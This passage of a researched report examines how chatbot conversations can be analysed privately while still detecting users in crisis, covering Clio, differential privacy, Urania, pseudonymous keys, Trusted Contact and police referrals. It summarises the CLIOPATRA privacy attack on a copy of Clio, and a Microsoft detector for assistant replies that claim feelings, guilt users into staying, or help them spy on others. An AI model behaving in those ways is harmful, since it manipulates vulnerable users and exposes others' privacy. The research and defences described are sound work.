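A useful test would measure how many repeat targets a detector finds, rather than how many conversations it flags. Researchers could collect chats from users whom specialists had judged to be repeat targets, and from similar users who had described a single incident. They could then run the same detector on separate chats, on chats linked by account, and on linked chats with consistent labels for the other people mentioned. Comparing the first two results would show how much linking by account helps. Comparing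 the last two would show whether it also helps to know that all four of Leah's chats are about the same boy.

Researchers would need a separate test for victims who appear only in other users' chats. They would have to use the original names to establish which chats were about the same person, then check how many of those chats could still be linked after each method of masking the names.

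## Group-level analysis: minimum sizes and added noise

A company that publishes only groups of conversations and their sizes might report "Students ask how to deal with bullying: 0.3% of conversations." Whether Leah's chat is included in that figure depends on how the company groups conversations and how small a group it will publish.

### How Clio groups conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built to produce such reports and now calls Anthropic Insights. For research, it works in five steps:

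1. A language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. Software converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, and groups conversations whose numbers are similar.
3. The system drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group, again without private details.
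5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

"Private" here covers small communities and organisations as well as individuals, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15. A description that named Northmere High would probably fail the last check.

Leah's message could lose its most important part in the first step, before any minimum size applies. A model might sum it up as "The user wants help coping with harassment by someone they know", which leaves out her age and her last sentence. Each conversation also gets only one description and goes into only one group, even though Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. Leah could therefore be counted as a harassed user but not as a suicidal one.

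To test accuracy, Tamkin's team generated 19,476 chats in several languages on known topics. The system put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A separate privacy audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private data in any published group. The accuracy figure suggests that the system handles common topics well, but it doesn't show the same for rare ones, because a system could misplace every chat in the rarest 5% and still score about 94%.

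Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns", and that it can't prove that a behaviour is absent. If a report contains no group about stalking, some users may still have written about it. Anthropic's safety staff use Clio without the minimum sizes and can trace its results to accounts, but researchers can't.

### What outside researchers received in 2026

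In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced the results of a pilot in which three outside teams designed their own studies of Claude conversations. The teams came from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study used a separate sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote the questions and received group descriptions and counts, but never saw a conversation.

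This was enough to learn about common behaviour. The Stanford team found that over half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. People were most likely to bring such work to Claude when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on law or money. The Oxford team is studying how users feel, and in its early results, users were more positive when Claude was warmer.

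The Oxford study depends on a model's judgement of people's emotions. Anthropic warns in its appendix on the pilot that the 2024 accuracy figures apply only to conversation topics. The original paper did not validate judgements of users' emotional state or of the model's behaviour, so its 94% accuracy figure does not show that a count of distressed users is accurate.

These mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic withheld the results of one question from the Oxford team because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading groups. The teams had tested their questions on WildChat, the public collection, where they could check the answers against the text. But people use WildChat more casually than Claude, and some questions that worked there failed on Claude's data.

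METR used a better check for its study, which relies on Claude's guesses about how long a task would take without AI. The team compared such guesses with known times from an earlier study of software developers. Researchers who wanted to count people in crisis could likewise test their question on conversations that clinicians had already labelled.

Anthropic also warns that group descriptions tend to sound too alarming. The instructions for writing them slightly favour groups that clearly describe harm, and the model tends to report even minor problems. A question that assumes a problem makes this worse. Asked "What is this user distressed about?", the model would find some distress in a request for a soup recipe. Anthropic recommends allowing the answer "nothing notable", and using fixed categories instead of open-ended groups to measure how common something is. The size of an open-ended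 group partly reflects chance, because two runs on the same conversations produce different groups.

### What a higher minimum would hide

Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave them to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users. The specialists found no privacy failures under Anthropic's definition, which drew on the EDPB's three tests. But they linked one group to a popular open-source software project because the group's description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording.

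Knowing that many unrelated people use a popular tool doesn't expose any of them. But to make sure a private tool could never be revealed this way, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group "substantially" in future studies. It will also change how the system writes descriptions.

A higher minimum would apply to every topic, including those that have nothing to do with software. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, these hypothetical minimums would have the following effect:

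| Minimum group size | Rarest topic that can appear |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 conversations |
| 200 | 1 in 1,250 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 250 |

Anthropic could raise the minimum only for groups about software, which would deal with the auditors' finding and keep small groups of harassed or suicidal users visible. But there is a case for stricter limits on sensitive topics. According to the appendix, narrowing a group down to twenty real people is much less concerning if they like swimming than if they want advice on ending a relationship. By the same reasoning, groups about abuse or suicide would need the highest minimums, so the people who most need protection would be the first to disappear from the results.

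### An attack on a copy of Clio

Minimum sizes and model-written summaries don't provide a mathematical guarantee of privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers and recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the synthetic chats they targeted. When the attack produced an answer, it was almost always right. The attack succeeded less often when Clio analysed more conversations.

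In its response to the researchers, Anthropic commented on how feasible the attack would be in practice, acknowledged the overall risk from this class of attack, and said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and tighter limits on who can use the system. Annamalai and colleagues doubt these measures will be enough without a formal guarantee. They also criticise the Imperial College audit for assuming too weak an attacker. In its appendix, Anthropic considers outsiders who try to interfere with a study, but judges that the reward wouldn't justify the difficulty.

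The 65% figure shows that all the layers can fail together, but it doesn't measure how often they would fail on the real service. Kairouz works at Google and helped develop Urania, a rival system that does have a formal guarantee.

### How noise protects one person

An exact total can reveal something about one person, even when the group is large. Suppose a school's chatbot reports that 57 pupils have written about self-harm. Leah then deletes her account, and the total in the next report is 56. Anyone who knows that nothing else changed can tell that Leah was one of the 57, even though both totals are above a minimum group size of 50.

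Percentages can also reveal a category that the system hides for being too small. In an example from Anthropic's appendix, 70% of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium. The system hides the high-frustration category, but a reader can work out that it contains exactly one conversation. Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only if it leads to an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

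Differential privacy prevents such deductions by adding random noise to the results, so that any result is almost as likely with Leah's data as without it. For every possible set of results:

P(with Leah) ≤ e^ε × P(without Leah) + δ

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person can change the odds, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where that limit fails.

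A simple system could count each user once, in one group, and publish a group only if:

size + noise > 1 + ln(1/(2δ)) / ε

The noise comes from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. It is equally likely to be positive or negative, its average distance from zero is 1/ε, and large values are rare. The right-hand side is the threshold a group must pass to appear. Its formula ensures that a group containing only Leah appears with probability exactly δ.

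With ε = 0.5 and δ = one in a million, the bar is:

1 + ln(500,000) / 0.5 = 1 + 13.12 / 0.5 ≈ 27.2

A group of 12 vulnerable users appears only if the noise is above 15.2, and the chance of that is ½ × e^(−15.2/2), or about 1 in 4,100. A group of 60 is left out only if the noise is below −32.8, and the chance of that is about 1 in 26 million.

If Leah joined the group of 12, the group's chance of appearing in a report would rise from 0.024% to 0.040%, a factor of 1.65 (e^0.5), which is the largest increase that ε = 0.5 allows. Someone who saw the group in a report could therefore conclude very little about whether she was in the group.

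The table shows how the results change with ε, keeping δ at one in a million.

| ε | Bar | Chance that 12 users appear | Chance that 60 appear | Chance that 200 appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 | 14.1 | 6% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 27.2 | 0.02% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 132.2 | 0.0003% | 0.04% | 99.9% |

Leaving small groups out of a report can hide many people in total. If a service had 1,000 different groups of 12 vulnerable users, a report with ε = 0.5 would most likely show none of the groups, although they contain 12,000 people. The company could merge them into a few large groups that easily exceed the reporting threshold, but a label broad enough to cover them all, such as "personal problems", would be almost useless to a safety team.

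### Google's Urania

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses noise at every stage where private data could affect the published results. A differentially private algorithm chooses the centres of the groups, and each conversation joins the group with the nearest centre. The system then adds noise to each group's size and skips groups that fall below a threshold. A model picks up to five keywords, from a list of about 200, for each conversation in a sample from each remaining group. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes the group's description using only the most common keywords.

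The model that writes the description never receives a conversation, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the model leaving out names. But a list of 200 words can't cover everything that matters to a safety team. If "stalking" isn't on the list, a group of stalking victims might get a description based on "relationship", "phone" and "advice". Some versions of Urania build the list privately from the chats, which makes rare words less likely to be included.

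Liu and colleagues compared Urania's results with those of a simplified Clio on the same public chats:

| Privacy setting | ε for grouping | ε for keywords | Topics recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | No limit | 91% |
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 72% |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 46% |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 27% |
| High | 2 | 1 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the very low setting to 300 at the high one. Even the high setting is fairly weak by the standards of the example above, because its ε values add up to about 5, counting the steps for sizes and the keyword list.

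Between the very low and low settings, Urania lost only 11% of its groups but 36% of the topics it had recovered. The researchers suspect the method systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation, but they couldn't tell which. The loss matters a great deal for protection if the missing topics include abuse and self-harm, but hardly at all if they are mostly variants of coding help. The researchers blame much of the loss on the grouping algorithm, which places many group centres badly when privacy is strict, so a better algorithm might recover some topics without weakening the privacy guarantee.

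A language model that compared descriptions from the two systems preferred Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases. That is compatible with losing most topics, since a report can clearly describe the ones it includes. Both systems' descriptions were still poor, averaging below 1.4 when a model scored each one separately from 1 to 5.

Google has since used Urania on a much larger collection of 2.1 million conversations in which people used Gemini to create or edit images (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*). The total ε was at most 0.04, and the researchers excluded groups of fewer than 50 conversations. They still obtained about 800 groups, including "Playful Baldness Transformations in Image Editing".

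Such strict privacy was practical because the groups were large, averaging about 2,600 conversations each. Under the simple rule above, an ε of 0.04 would put the minimum group size at about 329. Urania's method differs from that rule, but the comparison shows why an analysis with strict privacy can report a popular joke but not a rare danger.

### Methods that lose detail more gradually

Newer systems are designed to avoid Urania's sudden losses. In *Calliope* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), a model chooses keywords for each document, and the system drops the rare ones using a close variant of the rule above. A model then turns the remaining keywords into topics, sorts the documents into them, and repeats the process within each topic. With stricter privacy, fewer keywords remain and the topics become broader. If none remain, the model suggests topics from its general knowledge.

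Calliope's topics matched the known labels in test data better than Urania's. However, the tests used short requests, bank queries, tweets, film reviews and news articles, so they don't show how well Calliope handles long chats. Broad, sensible topics can also make errors harder to notice. A Calliope report that merged stalking into "relationship advice" would look fine, while Urania's failures at a strict setting may look strange enough to make an analyst suspicious.

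Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) note in *SHIP* that private methods of discovering categories can miss the less frequent ones. Their system first finds the categories that clear the privacy threshold, then uses a model to suggest others that are likely to be present and sorts conversations into those too. Given "bullying" and "exam stress" from a school's data, the model could suggest "self-harm" even if too few pupils had mentioned it for the system to discover it.

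To compare systems, Chen and colleagues had a model answer broad questions about a collection using only each system's published results. On synthetic chats with ε = 1, about 65% of the statements based on Urania's results were correct, but they covered only 17.7% of the findings in the full data. On WildChat, SHIP's answers covered 84% to 89% across the privacy settings. The researchers designed SHIP for this kind of question and acknowledge that their reference answers use three levels of categories, as SHIP does, which may favour it.

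SHIP poorly described how conversations move from one topic to another. Even at ε = 10, a weak privacy guarantee, it mostly lost the longer sequences. Many users may write about bullying, lost sleep or suicidal thoughts, but far fewer go through all three in that order, and the system treats each complete sequence as a separate category. The same problem would affect any attempt to publish the histories that reveal a worsening crisis or a returning stalker.

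### Counting a danger named in advance

Discovering a small group is harder than counting one that is already named. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) proposes a system in which analysts fix the list of concepts before they process any private records. One record can count partly towards several concepts, so Leah's message could contribute to both "harassment" and "suicidal thoughts".

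If the list of categories is public from the start, a category's name reveals nothing about the users. The company then doesn't need a minimum size to hide the names of small categories, and can publish a noisy count for each. With ε = 0.5 and each user counted once, the published count for 12 stalking victims would be between 6 and 18 about 95% of the time. Razeghi's system publishes only the leading concepts, but the version that adds noise to every count could publish them all without weakening the privacy guarantee.

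So 12 users who would almost never appear as a newly discovered group could appear as a rough count. Counting helps only with dangers that someone has thought of in advance, and it requires a very accurate classifier. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of 250,000 conversations, it would add about 250 false cases to the 12 real ones, a much bigger error than the added noise.

### One conversation or one user

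Urania's and Calliope's guarantees each cover a single record, such as one conversation, rather than everything a user has written. This is a serious gap for people who write repeatedly about the same problem. If the simple rule counted conversations instead of users, one person's 30 chats about a stalker would pass the threshold of 27 about 87% of the time, even with no one else in the group. Clio's minimum number of accounts prevents this, though without a formal guarantee.

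Razeghi instead caps the total that each user can contribute. With a cap of one, Leah's four chats about Callum count no more than a single chat from someone else. That is correct for counting people, but it hides that Callum keeps coming back. A cap of four would preserve more of the repetition but need four times as much noise, raising the average error in the example from 2 to 8. Razeghi tested this kind of protection on product and restaurant reviews, not on chats.

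A company could avoid the problem by working out each user's history before adding noise. It could put each user in one category, such as "no reported harassment", "one incident" or "repeated incidents", then publish noisy counts of the users in each. Leah would count once, as a repeat target. The company would have to keep her chats linked until it finished counting, but the published table would contain no linked records.

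### Which vulnerable groups remain countable

Strict privacy is compatible with measuring a common danger, as long as analysts don't divide it too finely. Suppose that a sample contains one conversation each from 250,000 users, and 0.15% of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning, the share that OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT's weekly users. Suppose also that a tenth of these people are teenagers, and that someone is harassing a tenth of those teenagers. The chance that each group appears, using the simple rule, would be:

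| Group | Users in the sample | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with explicit signs of suicidal planning | 375 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Teenagers among them | 38 | 99.8% | 0.004% |
| Harassed teenagers among them | 4 | 0.0004% | 0.0001% |

Tightening ε from 0.5 to 0.1 leaves the overall group visible but hides the teenagers. The harassed teenagers, Leah's group, are hidden at both settings. A company could still learn from this report that it needs a better response to suicidal users in general, but not that some of them also need help with a harasser.

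A larger sample would partly solve this problem, because the number of users a topic needs in order to appear depends on ε and δ, not on the number of conversations. With ten times as many users, the sample would contain about 380 suicidal teenagers, enough to appear even with ε = 0.1. It would also contain about 38 who were being harassed, enough to appear with ε = 0.5. Similarly, if Anthropic quadrupled its minimum group size, it could keep equally rare topics visible by sampling four times as many conversations.

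The computing cost is unlikely to stop a company from analysing more conversations. Tamkin's team estimated in 2024 that analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49, so a million would cost about $490 at that rate. The need to process more people's private chats and have staff check more group descriptions is a better reason to limit the analysis. And if a service has only 12 users in a particular kind of danger, they will stay below a minimum of 27 even if the company analyses every conversation it holds.

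## Keeping a way to reach the user

A company can learn from a table of noisy counts that about 12 of its users have a stalker, but nobody can use the table to help them. Helping them requires a way to trace the pattern back to an account, and Anthropic keeps one for its own safety work.

When Anthropic's safety staff run Clio, they can trace a group of conversations back to its accounts, and they switch off both the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check. Tamkin and colleagues explain that staff otherwise couldn't identify and act against users who break the rules. Anthropic instead protects privacy by limiting access. Only a small number of authorised staff can see the results, and if a group looks suspicious, designated reviewers read flagged conversations in a secure environment. Anthropic takes no automatic action based on a group alone.

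So even the company that built Clio gives up the tool's anonymity when it needs to deal with a particular user. A company that wants to help individual users has to do the same, and control who can trace chats back to an account.

The cases Anthropic has published are all about abuse of the service:

- a network of accounts producing search-engine keywords, although none of the conversations broke the rules individually
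- many accounts using the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play
- accounts reselling access to Claude
- users producing campaign material before the 2024 US elections

None is about finding a user in danger. Clio is probably better suited to catching spammers, whose chats form large groups because they send similar text from many accounts. Leah's chats would more likely be split among several groups, such as bullying, sleep and phone settings.

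Anthropic has also used Clio to find errors in its safety classifiers, which could help vulnerable users more. Staff compared how often the classifiers flagged each group of conversations with how concerning Claude judged the group to be. They found that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged job applications. The same comparison might show that a crisis detector misses suicidal hints in requests for poems.

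### Detecting during the chat, stripping afterwards

A company can avoid having to find a user again by responding before the conversation ends. Anthropic runs a classifier on active conversations on Claude.ai. If it detects possible suicidal thoughts, a banner offers a helpline or a chat with a trained professional. The contacts come from ThroughLine, which maintains a network of helplines in more than 170 countries. Under Anthropic's published protocol for suicide and self-harm, the contacts depend on the user's location. The banner also appears for fiction centred on suicide and for people asking how to help someone else.

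The classifier can use every word of the conversation because it runs before anything is masked. Nobody at Anthropic needs to know who the user is, and the banner requires only a rough location. The company could then strip the transcript thoroughly and keep one extra field, "banner shown". From July 2027, California will require operators of companion chatbots to report how many crisis referrals they issue each year, without any personal information. This total is easy to produce from stripped records, but it counts referrals rather than people, and many of the referrals may have gone to people writing fiction.

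The banner can reach only someone who is still looking at the screen. Anthropic describes the classifier as scanning active conversations, so it would probably miss the user who mentioned leaving a football team, giving away a dog and settling debts in three separate chats. Anthropic has published scores for Claude's replies but not the classifier's recall or precision. In multi-turn tests, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios about suicide and self-harm, up from 56% for Opus 4.1.

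Even a banner that appears at the right moment may not lead anyone to call. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental health problems who had used chatbots for emotional support. Chatbots had suggested professional or crisis support to 89% of them, and nearly all of those people approved of the suggestion. But the survey found no association between these suggestions and contacting a professional. People whose chatbots had suggested talking to a friend, relative or peer had twice the odds of contacting a trusted person. This doesn't prove that the suggestions worked, since a chatbot may mostly suggest friends to people who have mentioned having some.

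### A pseudonym and a locked key

A company that keeps a link to the account can still hide the user's identity from the staff who read the chats. One possible system would work like this:

1. Software replaces each account ID with a code, such as "User 4471", and stores the list of codes and accounts separately in encrypted form.
2. Detectors and reviewers see only the coded chats, in order and with rough dates.
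3. A reviewer who thinks User 4471 is in danger asks two colleagues to unlock that entry in the list.
4. Each colleague holds half of the key, so neither can unlock the entry alone. The system records who asked and why.

The reviewer can follow a worsening crisis or a returning harasser, but doesn't learn who owns the account unless the colleagues agree.

Reading the coded chats before unlocking any identity matters because most alarms are false. The hypothetical crisis detector from earlier raised 11,335 alarms a week per million users, of which 1,350 were correct. Unlocking an identity for every alarm would expose almost 10,000 people who weren't in crisis. If reviewers dismissed 90% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the true ones, they would unlock about 2,280 identities a week. Of those, 56% would belong to people in crisis, but about 1,000 people who weren't in crisis would still lose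 their anonymity.

Often, nobody needs to look up the user's identity. A reviewer could write a message to "User 4471", and a separate system could deliver it the next time that person logged in. Leah would receive an offer of help with the harassment without any employee learning her name. The company would need her identity only to involve somebody else, such as a parent or an ambulance crew.

The message wouldn't reach Leah if she never logged in again, and unlocking her identity might reveal only an email address and a false birth year. Finding two key holders at 2.40 a.m. could also take too long. The list is a risk too, because a hacker, a dishonest employee or someone with a court order could use it to put names back on all the coded chats.

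### What the law says about keeping the key

The GDPR allows a company to keep such a key if it protects the key and stores it separately from the coded chats. The chats remain personal data, so the company needs a legal basis for holding them. It can't keep them identifiable for longer than their purpose requires, and it can't use a key kept for emergencies to target advertising.

Users also keep their rights over the coded copies. If Leah asks the company to delete her data, it generally has to find and delete User 4471's chats too. A company that can show it can no longer identify its users is exempt from most such requests, unless the user supplies information that makes identification possible. This gives companies a reason to destroy the key, even though they could then no longer reach anyone.

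Information about someone's suicidal thoughts is health data, for which the GDPR has stricter rules. A company can use health data without consent to protect someone's "vital interests" only if that person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. An adult typing to a chatbot can usually consent, so a company would probably need explicit consent or a specific law that allows the monitoring. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 is such a law. It allows organisations, under certain conditions, to use health data without consent to safeguard children and adults at risk. It also makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly re-identify people in de-identified data without the consent of the organisation responsible for the data, although there are defences, including for preventing crime.

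HIPAA lets US hospitals attach a code to a de-identified record so that they can identify the patient later, provided that the code isn't derived from information about the patient and the hospital keeps the method of reversing it secret. A random number meets the first condition, but a scrambled phone number doesn't. HIPAA doesn't normally cover consumer chatbots, though a chatbot company could follow the same rule voluntarily.

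### Detection on the phone or in sealed hardware

A detector on Leah's phone could scan her message before she sent it and show her a helpline, without reporting anything to anyone. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, tested similar software for a different purpose. It ran in the browser and checked each message for names, postal and email addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and dates of birth. Before sending, the user could remove each detail, replace it with a fake, or make it vaguer.

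Ten computer science students tried a simulated ChatGPT with and without this tool. Without it, they concentrated on their tasks and showed limited concern for privacy. With it, they protected more information. The study was small and used invented data, so we can learn little from it about how people behave in a crisis. But the tool has a side effect, because if Leah removed Callum's name before sending her message, no detector at the company could use the name, however carefully the company handled her data.

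A detector on the user's phone can use the full text, the time, and any earlier chats stored there. Only people with access to the phone could identify the user through it, but they could include a violent partner who checks her phone, which may put her in danger. The detector would also have to be small enough to run on a phone, so it would probably make more mistakes than a large model, and the company wouldn't find out about them. The privacy gain is limited too, because a chatbot that runs on the company's servers still has to receive the message to answer it.

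Scanning on people's own devices is controversial. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) cites researchers who warned in 2021 that scanning devices for child abuse images would create serious security and privacy risks. One worry is that once a scanner is on every phone, an update could make it look for something else or send reports to somebody.

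Sealed hardware is a compromise in which the crisis detector runs on a server built to stop even the company's staff from looking inside. A special processor keeps the data encrypted in memory, and the user's phone checks a signed description of the server's software before sending anything. Apple announced a related design, Private Cloud Compute, for its AI features in 2024. A chatbot company could run a large detector this way and allow only one kind of output, such as an instruction to show a banner.

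The detector could then use a user's linked chats without exposing them to employees, but researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract data from supposedly sealed processors. Also, if nobody can read the chats, nobody can check an alarm before acting on it, which is acceptable for showing the user a banner but not for calling a parent.

### Alerting someone the user knows

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults, launched in May 2026. A user names one adult, such as a friend or relative, who has a week to accept. If OpenAI's software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the situation, with the aim of finishing within an hour. If they agree that the risk may be serious,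 OpenAI sends the contact a short message to tell them that self-harm came up in a worrying way and suggest that they check in.

The software and the reviewers can use the original conversation, but the contact gets no transcript. To notify the contact, the company has to connect the chat to an account and the account to the contact. The contact learns the user's identity and one very sensitive fact, but the user agreed to this in advance and gets a warning first.

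The main weakness of Trusted Contact is that the user has to set it up before the crisis. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer opened a new account and saw no mention of the feature. When she asked ChatGPT's voice mode about it, it first suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said the feature didn't yet work in voice mode and that adoption was good, but gave no numbers.

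Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, told NPR that people in her focus groups had wanted an option like this, which they could set up while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, another psychologist, pointed out that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 62% of participants said they had turned to AI partly because they didn't want to burden or worry anyone, which may also make them reluctant to name a contact. Another reason, given by 40%, was that they had nobody they trusted to talk to, so they may have no contact to name.

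OpenAI sends similar alerts to parents who have linked their account to a teenager's, but the alerts have failed in tests. Teenagers can't simply choose a safer adult to receive them. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* lists as an open question whether chatbots can recognise when involving a parent would be dangerous. These alerts wouldn't help Leah, because her account lists her age as 27 and no parent has linked to it.

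### Watching the chatbot instead of the user

Microsoft researchers propose avoiding most of these problems by monitoring what the chatbot writes. Their detector, described in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, looks for eight kinds of behaviour in an assistant's replies:

- claiming to be conscious
- claiming human experiences, such as a childhood
- claiming to have a body
- claiming to have emotions
- asking the user to stay because the assistant needs them
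- presenting itself as better than human relationships
- promising to agree with the user whatever happens
- helping the user spy on someone or expose their private information

The researchers generated 47,062 replies from several language models, using prompts designed to provoke these behaviours. A model labelled every reply for all eight behaviours, and only 2.7% of the 373,873 labels were positive. The best detector uses a simple statistical model to pick out suspicious replies and a language model to check them. This saves money because most replies never reach the more expensive language model. On a sample of the public WildChat conversations, it reduced the number of expensive checks by 97%.

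The detector had an average precision of 0.86 and an average recall of 0.76 on a separate set of about 190 replies labelled by one person. If 100 replies showed one of these behaviours, it would find about 76 and wrongly flag about 12 others. The behaviours were more common in the test set than they would be in ordinary chats, so precision could be lower in practice. The researchers estimated precision at 0.76 in real conversations with Replika, a companion app, with a wide margin of error. They couldn't estimate recall there because they had checked only flagged replies.

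The detector can show which behaviours are becoming more common and whether they persist. In 705 conversations from a study of delusions linked to chatbots, a reply that followed a flagged one was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to show the same behaviour, depending on the behaviour. A company could use the detector to notice that a new model gives clingy replies more often, without reading anything users had written.

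The detector couldn't identify which users had been harmed, because it had no information about them or what happened to them afterwards. A message like "I missed you" may amuse one user and convince another that the chatbot is the only one who cares. The researchers haven't yet tested which patterns predict harm.

The survey of chatbot users with mental health problems asked whether a chatbot had ever encouraged something harmful, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an unfounded belief. At least one of these was reported by 44% of participants without recent active suicidal thoughts, 67% of those with them, and 19 of the 21 who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital in the past year. These are recollections, and people in worse health may remember or interpret replies differently. But a system with access only to the replies could count such replies without showing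 that the people most at risk were receiving more of them.

Replies aren't anonymous by themselves either. For example, "I'm sorry that Callum has found your new number" repeats much of what Leah wrote. A company could reduce this risk by running the detector immediately and storing only the counts.

### Earlier help, false alarms and the police

Cheon's team describes two cases that illustrate the arguments for and against monitoring. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but didn't tell the police. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the killings, but it would have given the police a chance to. In September 2026, a woman in Florida told Claude she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic alerted the authorities, and officers arrested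 her for making written threats. The arrest may have stopped an attack or punished someone who never meant to carry one out.

Involving the police is particularly risky when the only person in danger is the user. Cheon and colleagues cite earlier research warning that automatic detection of suicide risk on social media could lead to confrontations with police or unnecessary stays in psychiatric hospitals. If a chatbot with a billion users reported everyone still flagged after the review process imagined above, which removes 90% of false alarms, it would send police to about a million people a week who weren't in crisis. A company would need a far stricter standard for calling the police than for showing a banner.

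Cheon and colleagues therefore recommend sending self-harm cases to crisis support or emergency services that can reduce the risk, and reserving police reports for threats to others. They also argue that a person should review each case and that companies should publish which facts decide a case, such as a target, a weapon or a date. When they compared these standards with 27 documents from six US companies, no company had disclosed its specific thresholds or said whether it would tell users about a report afterwards. Only OpenAI stated that people make the decision, and only OpenAI limited reports to imminent risks, although its broader privacy policy doesn't rule out other reports. In August 2025 the company said it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police. The study covers only published policies, so some companies may be more careful in practice than their documents suggest.

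Supporters of monitoring can reasonably reply that most of these objections are to the police, and that a company can help in gentler ways. Participants in Varadarajan's survey considered detection important, rating a chatbot's ability to recognise a crisis at 4.16 out of 5, though they rated openness about the limits of privacy slightly higher, at 4.34.

They disagreed much more about what should happen next. The researchers asked them to rank six possible replies to someone who said they were thinking of killing themselves. The most popular reply acknowledged the person's feelings and then showed crisis resources. Connecting the person to a human immediately was the first choice of 22% and the last choice of 25%.

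Participants at higher risk had a weaker preference for being referred elsewhere. On a scale from −3 (always prefer to continue the conversation) to +3 (always prefer resources or human contact), participants with no suicidal thoughts in the past year averaged +1.30. Those with any such thoughts averaged +0.54, and those with two or more signs of risk averaged +0.07. The last group was therefore split or indifferent rather than opposed to referrals. But a company that designed its alerts around the average user would overestimate how much the people it most wanted to help prefer referrals.

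### Do people say less when someone may be watching?

If monitoring makes people hide that they are in crisis, a better detector could find fewer of them. The best evidence that people hide suicidal thoughts comes from healthcare. Teenagers interviewed for *Understanding adolescents' perspectives on suicide risk screening in primary care* said that they or their peers might not answer screening questions honestly because they feared their parents' reaction and didn't know what doctors had to pass on. *A Matter of Trust*, a review of confidentiality in the treatment of minors, reports that fear of parents finding out can make young people avoid medical care altogether.

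Adults have similar fears. In *Suicide risk communication and intervention preferences for veterans and service members*, 48% of respondents would let others know about suicidal thoughts, but only 20% would let a mental health worker visit them at home to discuss them. Those who preferred not to disclose suicidal thoughts were also the least willing to accept any kind of help proposed in the survey.

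Some people may use chatbots to avoid these consequences. In Varadarajan's survey, 21% had turned to AI partly because they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant's husband had Alzheimer's disease and would have had nobody to look after him if the participant had gone into hospital. Still, only 6% gave fear or distrust of the system as their main reason.

People also seem more open with a machine than with a person. *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being* cites an experiment by Lucas and colleagues in which people were more willing to share personal information with an agent run by a computer than with one run by a human. Users could become less open if they know that humans review their chats. Even linking chats to an account may put some people off. In *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, young adults with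 suicidal thoughts discussed an automated text service and worried that someone could trace their messages through their phone number.

Other studies suggest that many users would keep using chatbots as they do now. People with mental health disorders interviewed for *A Conditional Companion* (2026) didn't discuss privacy in detail, even though they used chatbots for support. Women in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) shared sensitive details about their reproductive health, although some feared that the government could subpoena their conversations about abortion. But studies of current users can't settle the question, because they leave out people who were too worried to use a chatbot.

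A specific warning may have more effect than a general awareness of risk. In *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026), participants imagined how a fictional Reddit user would react to an estimate of how identifiable a post was. Many imagined the user making details vaguer, while others imagined the user deleting the post, not publishing it or leaving Reddit. These predictions are weak evidence of what real users would do, and Reddit posts are public, unlike chats.

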